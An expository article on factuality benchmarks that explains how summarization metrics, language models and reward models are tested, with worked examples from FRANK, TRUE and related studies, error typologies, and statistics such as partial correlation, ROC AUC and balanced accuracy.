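# Benchmarks for Factuality: Testing Metrics, Language Models and Reward Models

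## What factuality benchmarks test and how they are scored

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that measures how well software handles facts. Researchers build them because language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another, produce fluent sentences that may be false or add information that isn't in the document they are supposed to follow. Much of the early work dealt with automatic summaries of news articles. Later benchmarks also cover question answering, dialogue and web search.

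A factuality benchmark may test a language model, a factuality metric or a reward model. A factuality metric is an automatic method that scores whether evidence supports a text. A reward model scores answers so that a developer can train a language model on the scores or pick the best of several answers. A result of 80% means something different in each case, so it helps to look at one test item for each.

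### One test item of each kind

An item for testing a metric consists of a source, a text that a model wrote from it, and a human label. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) showed human annotators a summary that gives Phyllis Schlafly's age as 87, although the source reports that she died aged 92. The metric scores the summary against the source, and the benchmark compares that score with the human label, "inconsistent". Researchers call this kind of test meta-evaluation.

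A test item for a language model can consist of just a question and a reference answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, with the reference answer Tommy Morgan. The model receives only the question. A language model acting as grader then marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, or uses a fourth label if it cannot decide. Other items in the suite supply a long document and an instruction to answer only from that document. In both cases, the model writes the text to be graded during the test, so nobody can label it in advance.

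Each test item for a reward model is a prompt with several finished answers. One prompt in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a user's question about the basic differences between Test and one-day cricket. One answer is accurate, and the other three contain errors, some of them deep in the text. One error is that each Test side bats for at least four innings, when the real number is at most two. The reward model scores each answer and passes the item if the accurate one gets the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% in the earlier *RewardBench* (2024), which has two answers per prompt.

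This format compares answers to the same prompt because a reward model's score has no natural cut-off between accurate and inaccurate. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In the usual formulation, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, the probability that answer A beats answer B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r is the model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A prompted language model can be tested the same way without producing scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model reads all four answers in shuffled order and picks the best.

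### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

Factual consistency is agreement with a given source, regardless of whether the information is true. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) defines a text as consistent if all its factual information agrees with the grounding text, the document it is checked against. Sound inferences from the source also count as consistent. For example, *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, accepts a step that combines facts from several passages or applies a rule stated in one of them.

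*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues) describes factuality as "consistency with real-world facts". To check it, a benchmark needs an outside authority, such as a reference answer or evidence from the web.

A sentence can be true without being consistent with its source, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user who asks where the Games were held according to that document. The answer "On Mars" is consistent with the document but false, while "Paris" is true but inconsistent with it. The benchmark *FaithEval* includes counterfactual sources like this one to test whether a model answers from the source it is given.

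The problem is harder to notice when the source is truthful, because a right answer may come from the model's memory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) therefore pairs each question with two contexts, one with the key information and one without it. A faithful model answers when given the first context and abstains when given the second, for example by replying that it does not know. A correct answer without the key information counts against the model.

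Summaries raise the same difficulty. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but the journalist's own one-sentence summary and one model's summary both add "2016", which is correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) handles such cases name by name, checking whether the source supports the detail and, if not, whether it is still true.

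Researchers disagree on whether to count the added year as an error. Maynez and colleagues would allow it where background knowledge improves the summary, as when a sports reporter explains the game. Honovich and colleagues would not, because the truth of a statement about the world depends on what the person judging it knows and believes, while whether it agrees with a source text is better defined. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) also count it as an error, partly because the summarizers of the time were mostly wrong when they went beyond the article. This reason weakens as models improve, unlike Honovich and colleagues' argument.

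Attribution is the property that an identified source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) requires the system to supply the relevant passage P along with its statement s. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a chatbot says of George Harrison, "he was 25 years old". An annotator first has to restore what the conversation leaves implicit, that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) then supports the claim, though the reader has to do the subtraction. The paper leaves the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement supported by a bad source still counts as attributed.

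Papers do not reliably distinguish factuality from consistency with a source. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses the word "factuality" but treats the article being summarized as the "world", so it measures consistency. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. Bang and colleagues reserve it for text that conflicts with the input or the training data. Under their definition, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, it is out of date but not hallucinating. The safest way to tell what a benchmark measures is to look at what it compares the text with.

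### How the metrics work

The Schlafly item is short enough to work through by hand with each family of metrics. Its summary is "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87."

**Word overlap.** The oldest metrics count the words or n-grams (runs of n words) that two texts share. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary. BLEU, from machine translation, is based on precision, while ROUGE, from summarization, is based on recall or a combination of both. The reference is normally a human-written summary, but a consistency check can use the source instead. In this example, eight of the summary's twelve words occur in the source, so its precision is 0.67. Correcting 87 to 92 raises it to 0.75. A true paraphrase, "Schlafly, 92, passed away", gets 0.5, which is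 lower than the false summary's score. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a sentence about writing a paper in Vancouver, where adding "not" reverses the meaning but keeps nearly all the overlap.

**Embedding similarity.** *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The language model BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding sentence. The metric computes the cosine similarity between each summary token and each reference token, keeps the best match for each summary token, and averages these values to get precision. Recall is the same average taken over the reference tokens. Embeddings help with paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported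 cars", a mistake that embeddings can avoid. They help less with Schlafly's age, because two numbers in the same role are likely to have similar embeddings, and even a similarity of zero for "87" would lower the average by only about a twelfth.

**Natural language inference (NLI)** is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An NLI-based metric takes the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. If one text gives a person's age as 92 and the other as 87, they contradict each other, so a competent NLI model should give a low score.

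Long texts are difficult for NLI models because their training data consists mostly of single sentences. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both texts whole, the NLI model puts the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues instead score all twelve pairs of sentences and keep the highest score for each summary sentence. This gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence is easy to identify. However, the mean of the three scores is still 0.67, and a longer summary would dilute the error further. Taking the minimum would give 0.04, but it would also reject more well-supported summaries, because the NLI model would only have to misjudge one sentence.

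**Question-based metrics.** These work in four steps:

1. A model picks out spans of the summary, such as "Phyllis Schlafly" and "87", and writes a question for each: "Who has died?" and "At what age did Phyllis Schlafly die?"
2. A question-answering model answers from the source: "Phyllis Schlafly" and "92". It can also report that the source has no answer.
3. The metric compares each pair of answers. The names match and score 1; the ages do not and score 0.
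4. It averages over the questions, here to 0.5.

QAGS, a metric by Wang and colleagues, generates 20 questions from each summary and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. When the two answers differ, the question shows where the error lies, which an entailment score alone cannot do. But the metric misses any error that no question covers, and one mismatch among 20 questions barely changes the average score. Some metrics also generate questions from the source to detect what the summary left out.

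**LLM judges.** The most direct method is to give a large language model both texts and ask whether the source supports everything in the summary. A good judge answers no and cites the age. When the judge checks factuality instead of consistency, the prompt contains a reference answer in place of the source. The judge can skip details. Its verdict can also vary between runs, so Cheng and colleagues grade each answer to their short questions three times and average the grades.

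### From scores to a grade for the metric

Testing a metric means comparing its scores with human labels, and the choice of statistic affects the result. Suppose a metric scores six texts, three of which annotators found consistent.

| Score | Human label | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| 0.8 | consistent | consistent | consistent |
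| 0.7 | inconsistent | consistent (wrong) | consistent (wrong) |
| 0.4 | consistent | inconsistent (wrong) | consistent |
| 0.3 | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| 0.2 | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

Correlation measures how closely scores and human judgments rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relation, while Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. With the labels coded as 1 and 0, the six texts give a Pearson correlation of 0.57 and a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Correlation needs no threshold and can handle graded human ratings, but it is hard to convert into an error rate. Many studies also compute it between averages for whole systems, and Honovich and colleagues object that this gives little information about how well a metric judges a single text.

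ROC AUC, the statistic they prefer, is the area under a curve that plots the share of true detections against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random consistent text scores above a random inconsistent one. The three consistent and three inconsistent texts in the table form nine pairs. The consistent texts at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all three inconsistent texts, and the one at 0.4 scores above two, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUC resembles the win rate of a reward model, but it also compares texts about different sources, whereas a reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt.

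An application that filters out bad summaries needs a threshold, and balanced accuracy measures how well a metric performs at a given threshold. It is the average of the accuracy on consistent texts and the accuracy on inconsistent texts. At a threshold of 0.5, the metric correctly classifies two of the three consistent texts and two of the three inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 0.83, because the metric then classifies all three consistent texts correctly and still gets two of the inconsistent ones right. Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset using validation data, which is set aside for tuning. Using one fixed threshold for all datasets would be a harder test.

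They chose balanced accuracy because the share of consistent texts in their six datasets ranges from about 6% to 91%. If 90 of 100 texts are consistent, a metric that labels every text consistent gets 90% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Macro F1 also needs a threshold or a yes-or-no verdict. For each class, precision is the share of the metric's verdicts for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that the metric identifies correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. At a threshold of 0.5, both classes have an F1 of 0.67. At 0.35, the consistent class has 0.86 and the inconsistent class 0.80, for a macro F1 of 0.83. Macro F1 stays close to balanced accuracy here because the classes are equal in size. It falls to 0.47 for the metric that labels every example in the 90-to-10 set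 consistent.

### Why the three kinds of test depend on one another

A language model writes new answers for each test, so its score is only as reliable as the metric that grades them. Cheng and colleagues use LLM judges in all four parts of their suite. LLM judges also help build tests for reward models. For their factual questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models assess each answer independently and kept a label only when both agreed.

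Developers also use metrics in training. Laban and colleagues list several summarizers trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with higher rewards, using a reward that includes a question-based or NLI metric. Such a metric serves as a reward model. A reward model can also be used after training, in best-of-N, where the language model generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. So a metric that accepts the false claim that Schlafly died at 87 can inflate a language model's benchmark score and, when used as a reward, can train the next model to make the same kind of mistake.

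## FRANK: sorting factual errors and correlating metrics with human judgement

By 2021 researchers had published several metrics for the factual consistency of summaries, but nobody could tell which was best because each team had tested its metric on its own annotations. Pagnoni and colleagues cite three such sets, containing 200 sentences, 503 sentences and 470 summaries. All of these metrics also treated consistency as yes-or-no, so a summary with one wrong date counted the same as one that was entirely invented, and developers couldn't tell what kinds of mistakes their summarizers made.

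Pagnoni and colleagues built the FRANK benchmark in response. It tests every metric on the same 2,250 summaries, in which human annotators labelled each error by type.

### Seven types of error

The typology comes from linguistics. In frame semantics, a sentence describes an event or state through a predicate (usually the verb), its main participants, and optional circumstances such as time and place. Mistakes in these parts are predicate, entity and circumstance errors, respectively. Coreference and discourse link errors are mistakes in how sentences connect. Out-of-article and grammatical errors cover statements that a reader cannot check against the article.

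The paper illustrates the error types with a short text about vaccines. According to the text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists first had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, then identify possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials. Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but scientists do not expect it to be ready by the end of the year.

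| Type | What is wrong | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation conflicts with the source | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | A main participant, or its attribute, is wrong | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
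| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely" to be ready, straight after a sentence on the Ebola vaccine |
| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements is wrong | Scientists must "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
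| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Some errors in the table are not false statements. The coreference example agrees with the source, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell who "they" are. The out-of-article example could well be true, like the year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. Annotators chose "other" for only about 1% of errors, so the list is close to complete for these summaries.

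### Three annotators per sentence

The summaries cover 250 articles from each of two news datasets. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the highlights published alongside them, and its summaries are about three sentences long. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest. Five models summarized the CNN/DM articles, and four summarized the XSum articles.

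Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences in the context of its summary. They decided whether the sentence was factual and, if not, chose one or more error types. Workers had to complete a tutorial and score at least 85% on a qualification test to take part. Pagnoni and colleagues also added sentences they had deliberately corrupted, for instance by adding a negation or scrambling the words, and blocked workers who got fewer than half of these right.

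FRANK reports agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from guessing. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The three crowd workers had a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence is factual. Their kappa was 0.39 on the type of error, even though this figure covers only sentences that all three had judged faulty. Kappa between the workers' majority verdict and an expert was 0.86 on a sample of 201 items.

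Pagnoni and colleagues credit the typology for this last figure, since concrete categories give annotators something definite to look for. They compare it with 0.65 in an earlier study that also used three crowd workers. However, that study used different summaries and a different interface, and FRANK's workers had been trained and screened. In a pilot, annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries than when labelling single sentences, but the two tasks differed in the unit of judgement as well as the categories. It is therefore unknown how much the typology itself contributed.

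When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" in 69.7% of cases, probably because someone who has just read the article supplies the missing name without noticing. Workers also confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-article errors, because it is often unclear whether a statement contradicts the article or only adds to it.

By majority vote, 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained at least one error. On CNN/DM, the rate ranged from 24% for BART, a pretrained model, to 75% for the oldest network. On XSum, the best model made errors in 84% of its summaries. Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DM, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum.

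One cause of the difference is the training data. Goyal and Durrett (2021) point out in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that about three-quarters of XSum's own reference summaries contain noise or unsupported statements, so a model trained on them learns to add such statements. In their sample of BART's XSum summaries, 60% of the errors introduced new information. On CNN/DM, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. For example, one summary placed two boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

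The summarizers date from 2015 to 2020, so their error rates do not indicate how often current language models make errors. The gap between the two datasets still matters because it affects every test that uses FRANK.

### Why pooled correlations mislead

Annotators in FRANK label each sentence of a summary as having an error or not, and the summary's human score is the average of these labels. If a metric is graded by correlating its scores with the human scores over all 2,250 summaries, it can do well by reacting to the style of the dataset, because XSum summaries contain errors much more often than CNN/DM summaries. With the error rates above, a rule that calls every XSum summary wrong and every CNN/DM summary right would reach a balanced accuracy of about three-quarters.

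Four invented summaries from two systems show how the same thing happens with correlation. Higher scores are better here.

| System | Metric | Human | Metric minus system average | Human minus system average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.90, even though the metric gives the worse summary the higher score within each system. After subtracting the system averages, the correlation is −1.

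Partial correlation generalizes this step. It measures how closely two variables move together once the influence of a third has been removed. If M is the metric's score, H the human score and Z the variable to control for, then

r_MH·Z = (r_MH − r_MZ × r_HZ) / √((1 − r_MZ²)(1 − r_HZ²)).

Suppose the raw correlation between metric and human scores is 0.40, and both correlate 0.6 with the system. The numerator is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.64, so the partial correlation is only about 0.06.

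This formula treats the system as a single number, but in FRANK it is a category with nine values, one for each combination of model and dataset. So Pagnoni and colleagues fit one regression that predicts the metric's score from the category and another that predicts the human score, then correlate the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Because the category is the only predictor, each regression predicts the group's average, and computing the residuals is the same subtraction as in the table. For FEQA, a question-based metric, the line through all the data rises clearly, while the lines for the individual systems are almost flat.

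The correction also discards some useful information. A metric is right to give BART a better average than an older network, but a partial correlation does not reflect this. A developer choosing between summarizers needs that comparison of averages, while someone filtering the output of one summarizer needs the partial correlation. XSum poses another problem because two of the systems got 97% of their summaries wrong, which leaves little variation for any metric to match.

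### What the metrics detected

Besides FEQA, the comparison includes Wang and colleagues' question-based metric QAGS and two entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE. FactCC classifies whole sentences and was trained on summaries with artificial mistakes. DAE evaluates each grammatical link between two words separately. BERTScore here compares the summary with the article, while ROUGE compares it with the reference summary. The table gives each metric's partial correlation with the human scores.

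| Metric | Pearson, all data | Spearman, all data | Pearson, CNN/DM | Pearson, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All these values are low. A Pearson correlation of 0.27 means the metric accounts for about 7% of the variation in human scores within systems. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, came close to DAE and did better than both question-based metrics. Some metrics were tested at a disadvantage. DAE was trained on inputs of at most 128 tokens and was given truncated CNN/DM articles, and QAGS used 10 questions per summary instead of its usual 20.

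To find out which errors each metric detects, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the partial correlation. A large drop means that the metric's success depended on that group. FactCC was the best metric for predicate, entity and circumstance errors, but it was nearly useless on coreference and discourse link errors, even though its artificial training errors include swapped pronouns. QAGS also did better on predicate, entity and circumstance errors than on other types. Most of BERTScore's correlation came from out-of-article and grammatical errors. Both question-based metrics correlated negatively with discourse errors, perhaps because they had learned to generate questions about entities, and such questions don't test the links between events. DAE had the highest correlation with discourse errors.

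That last result did not hold up. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, repeated the analysis with BERTScore, a newer version of DAE, and BARTScore, which rates a summary by how probable BART finds it given the article. All three metrics were generally weakest on discourse errors. DAE was now best at out-of-article and grammatical errors and poor at everything else. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a metric that judges each link between two words separately cannot detect an error that spans several links. Their DAE was also trained on human annotations, and they flipped the labels of an error group instead of leaving the group out as the original analysis did, so either change could explain the difference. A profile of a metric's strengths by error type therefore applies only to the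 version of the metric and the method of calculation used.

FactCC, DAE and QAGS also did significantly better on CNN/DM summaries from older networks than on those from pretrained models. The later benchmark AggreFact examines this weakness more closely.

### Language models as judges on FRANK

Tests of LLM judges on FRANK have produced very different results. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) asked three models to rate each summary from 1 to 5 without explaining the rating. The partial Pearson correlations with the human scores were 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for Google's PaLM-2. A second method, in which the model wrote a question about the summary and answered it from the article, did no better. Fu and colleagues concluded that language models had a fundamental limitation in assessing factuality.

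A year later, *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.83 for GPT-4-turbo. Its prompt asks the judge to give a reason for each sentence of the summary and choose among FRANK's seven error types, "other error" and "no error". A summary's score is the share of its sentences without an error. This is probably a better way to use a judge, but the correlation is also pooled over all systems and both datasets. Calculated the same way, ROUGE-1 reaches 0.32, compared with a partial correlation of 0.14 in FRANK. SummaC reaches 0.83 and the question-based metric QAFactEval 0.84, so the pooled correlation does not separate the new method from these two older metrics.

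*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) calculates the correlation separately for each dataset, which removes the largest source of distortion but still mixes summaries from different systems. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reaches 0.66 on CNN/DM and 0.47 on XSum, compared with 0.49 and 0.07 for FactCC and 0.65 and 0.31 for QAFactEval. This is better evidence of real progress, mainly on XSum, because the scores for all the metrics use the same data and the same statistic.

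LLM judges are much better at detecting an error than at identifying its type. In Song and colleagues' test, GPT-4o separated faulty from correct sentences with a balanced accuracy of 91.8%, but it chose the right error type only 52.6% of the time, averaged over the seven types, compared with 14.3% for guessing. GPT-4-turbo recognized 64% of entity errors and 19% of discourse link errors.

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) report even lower figures in *InFi-Check*. GPT-4o named 50% of the entity errors in FRANK, 14% of the out-of-article errors, 6% of the coreference errors and none of the discourse link errors. Bai and colleagues scored whole summaries and counted each error type in a summary as a separate test, so a judge that correctly names one of two errors still fails on the other. They acknowledge that this understates performance when a summary has several errors.

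On the yes-or-no question, GPT-5 scored a balanced accuracy of 76.5% in their test and o3 scored 75.5%. The rule that looks only at the dataset would score about the same, although its score may not be based on exactly the same labels. It is hard to tell from FRANK alone whether the judges or the crowd labels are wrong.

### What typed labels cost and what they add

Sorting errors into types makes annotation less reliable, as the drop in kappa from 0.58 to 0.39 indicates. It also leaves too few examples of rare types to learn from or to measure. When Song and colleagues set aside 3,885 sentences of FRANK to train a BART classifier, only 41 had discourse link errors, and the model detected none in the test set. Scoring is also harder, because one sentence can contain several errors and annotators may each name a different one.

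Many later users have shortened FRANK's list of error types. *FRSUM* (2022), a training method for summarizers, keeps four types and puts the rest under "other". *Where did you get that?* (2025) applies the typology to summary statements with cited passages and drops both discourse types. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) gives its LLM evaluator four categories: out-of-article errors, entity errors, relation errors, and "sentence errors" for sentences that contradict the source completely. Honovich and colleagues had gone further in *TRUE* by using only yes-or-no labels, so that they could compare metrics across many kinds of text.

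Breaking results down by error type can reveal differences that an overall score hides. In the human evaluation of *FRSUM*, the method reduced factual errors by 10.6% on one dataset and 41.7% on the other. It removed the entity and circumstance errors it was designed for, but many out-of-article errors remained on XSum. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a fast detector that scores text against a rank table built from Wikipedia. Its AUC on FRANK is 0.585, barely better than chance. By type, the AUC is 0.646 for out-of-article errors and 0.562 for entity errors, with no detectable separation for coreference and discourse link errors. A developer could still use such a detector as a quick first check for invented names, but not for coreference or discourse link errors.

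Training on error types can also improve metrics. Bai and colleagues had language models write claims with errors of six types, leaving out grammatical errors, and trained a checker on them. A second version, trained on the same examples but with all the types merged into "hallucinated", did substantially worse on FRANK and on six other test sets that require only a yes-or-no verdict.

Some of the benefit attributed to detailed labels comes from knowing where the error is. Goyal and Durrett found that detectors trained on labels marking the unsupported words did better than detectors trained on whole-sentence labels, though neither kind of label included error types. Lee and colleagues prompted language models to correct faulty summaries after first identifying the faulty span, the error type, or both. On FRANK, all four models did best when prompted to identify only the span.

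### Locating errors without a fixed list

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) drop the fixed types and describe each error in a sentence of ordinary language. They argue that other formats are either too narrow or too vague. In one of their examples, an article reports that the police investigated the company Philips and let it continue operating. The summary states that Amazon was under investigation and was "ordered by the police to cease operations". If that phrase is only marked as wrong, a reader can't tell whether there was no such order or whether it came from someone other than the police. A description can explain that, according to the article, the company was allowed to continue.

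Their benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries with such descriptions, 284 of them free of errors. They started from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary. Only a quarter of the explanations could be used unchanged, and 27% needed difficult revision, so the researchers did the annotation themselves. They then had a language model suggest errors that the annotators had missed, and checked each suggestion. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent. Agreement between annotators on a double-annotated sample of 150 examples was 0.73, measured by kappa.

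Free-form descriptions of errors are harder to score than fixed labels because two people will word the same error differently. FINAL uses GPT-4o to match a model's list of errors with the reference list. If a model reports three errors, including both of the errors in the reference list, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. Compared with human matching, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. However, this method cannot evaluate older metrics that return a score without an explanation.

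Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models from 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o reached 0.59. Asking the models first whether a summary had any errors, and only then for a list, lowered the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.54, because they judged too many faulty summaries to be error-free at the first step. Even for a yes-or-no verdict, it worked better to have the model list every error and count the summary as inconsistent if it listed any.

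Many of the false alarms were about details the summary had left out, although the prompt told the models to check only what the summary contained. The models most often missed an error because the information the summary added was true. For example, one summary correctly says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on the asteroid Ryugu, but the article mentions only "an asteroid". When annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, GPT-4o detected 88.1% of the errors it had previously missed. It had been checking these details against its own knowledge instead of the article.

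## TRUE: the test of metrics across eleven datasets by Honovich et al.

FRANK covers only summaries of news articles, so a developer whose chatbot answers from Wikipedia passages could not use it to decide which metric to trust. A year later, Honovich and colleagues built TRUE from eleven existing English datasets covering summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. They converted every label to "consistent" or "inconsistent" and ran twelve metrics on the result.

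### Judging a metric one text at a time

Many earlier studies averaged a metric's scores over all the texts from one model, did the same with the human ratings, and measured how well the averages agreed across models. Errors on single texts can cancel out in such averages. If a metric wrongly rejects 20 of a summarizer's 100 summaries and wrongly accepts 20 others, its average for that summarizer is exactly right, although it misjudged 40 summaries. Someone who wants to withhold inconsistent texts from readers, or remove them from training data, needs to know how many of them the metric catches and how many consistent ones it wrongly rejects.

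Honovich and colleagues cite FRANK as an example of system-level correlation, which is not quite fair, because Pagnoni and colleagues correlated scores for individual summaries in FRANK after subtracting each system's average. Part of the objection still applies to FRANK, because nobody can convert a partial correlation of 0.27 into an error rate.

TRUE reports ROC AUC, which doesn't give an error rate for a filter, because it compares pairs of texts and a filter is applied to one text at a time. The paper's appendix therefore adds plain accuracy, using the threshold for each dataset that maximizes √(TPR × (1 − FPR)). TPR is the share of inconsistent texts that the metric flags, and FPR is the share of consistent texts that it flags by mistake. A metric that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1, so this formula gives zero.

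### Yes-or-no labels against error types

Honovich and colleagues defend yes-or-no labels against the objection by Pagnoni and colleagues that such labels hide the kind and extent of a summary's errors. They agree that a typology of errors is useful, but most existing datasets have no such labels, so a benchmark that required them would have had to leave out most tasks. A filter also needs only a yes-or-no label. Finally, they note that in machine translation, detailed error labels proved useful only after years of progress had made coarse ones too imprecise. They argue that in 2022, models that write from a source still made so many errors that coarse labels were enough.

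The comparison with machine translation weakens as models improve, and by the same reasoning typed labels should become more useful. Typed labels also convert easily to binary ones, as FRANK's did for TRUE, but recovering the type of an error from a binary label requires rereading the text. TRUE partly concedes this by asking anyone who collects detailed labels to supply a rule for converting them to binary ones. Explaining why the best metrics failed required reading 180 misclassified texts and sorting the failures by hand.

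The conversion also discards a distinction that four of the datasets make between a text that contradicts its source and one that the source merely fails to support. A metric that catches contradictions but misses unsupported additions gets one score for both. Merging the two categories has some merit, though, because FRANK's annotators often confused contradictions with additions.

### Eleven datasets and one label

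| Dataset | Task | Texts | Consistent | A text counts as consistent if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summarization | 671 | 33.2% | every sentence passes a majority vote of three annotators |
| SummEval | Summarization | 1,600 | 81.6% | all three experts rate its consistency 5 out of 5 |
| MNBM | Summarization | 2,500 | 10.2% | most of three annotators find no hallucination |
| QAGS-CNNDM | Summarization | 235 | 48.1% | every sentence passes a majority vote of three annotators |
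| QAGS-XSum | Summarization | 239 | 48.5% | every sentence passes a majority vote of three annotators |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 836 | 33.7% | the source entails it |
| Q² | Dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% | its one annotator found it consistent |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | the evidence supports it |
| FEVER | Fact verification | 18,209 | 35.1% | the evidence supports it |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 63,054 | 49.9% | the evidence supports it |
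| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 8,000 | 44.2% | it is a paraphrase of the source sentence |

MNBM is the dataset from Maynez and colleagues, and the two QAGS sets come from the paper that introduced the QAGS metric. For VitaminC, annotators saw a Wikipedia sentence before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes.

TRUE loses much of the detail in SummEval's ratings when it converts them to binary labels. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, but TRUE ignores the crowd workers and labels a summary consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 is labeled inconsistent, just like one rated 1, 1 and 1. The QAGS rule is more lenient. As Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, a sentence needs only two of three votes, so a three-sentence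 summary can pass with one "no" against every sentence. "Consistent" is therefore a stricter label in SummEval than in QAGS, even though both contain summaries of the same kind of news article.

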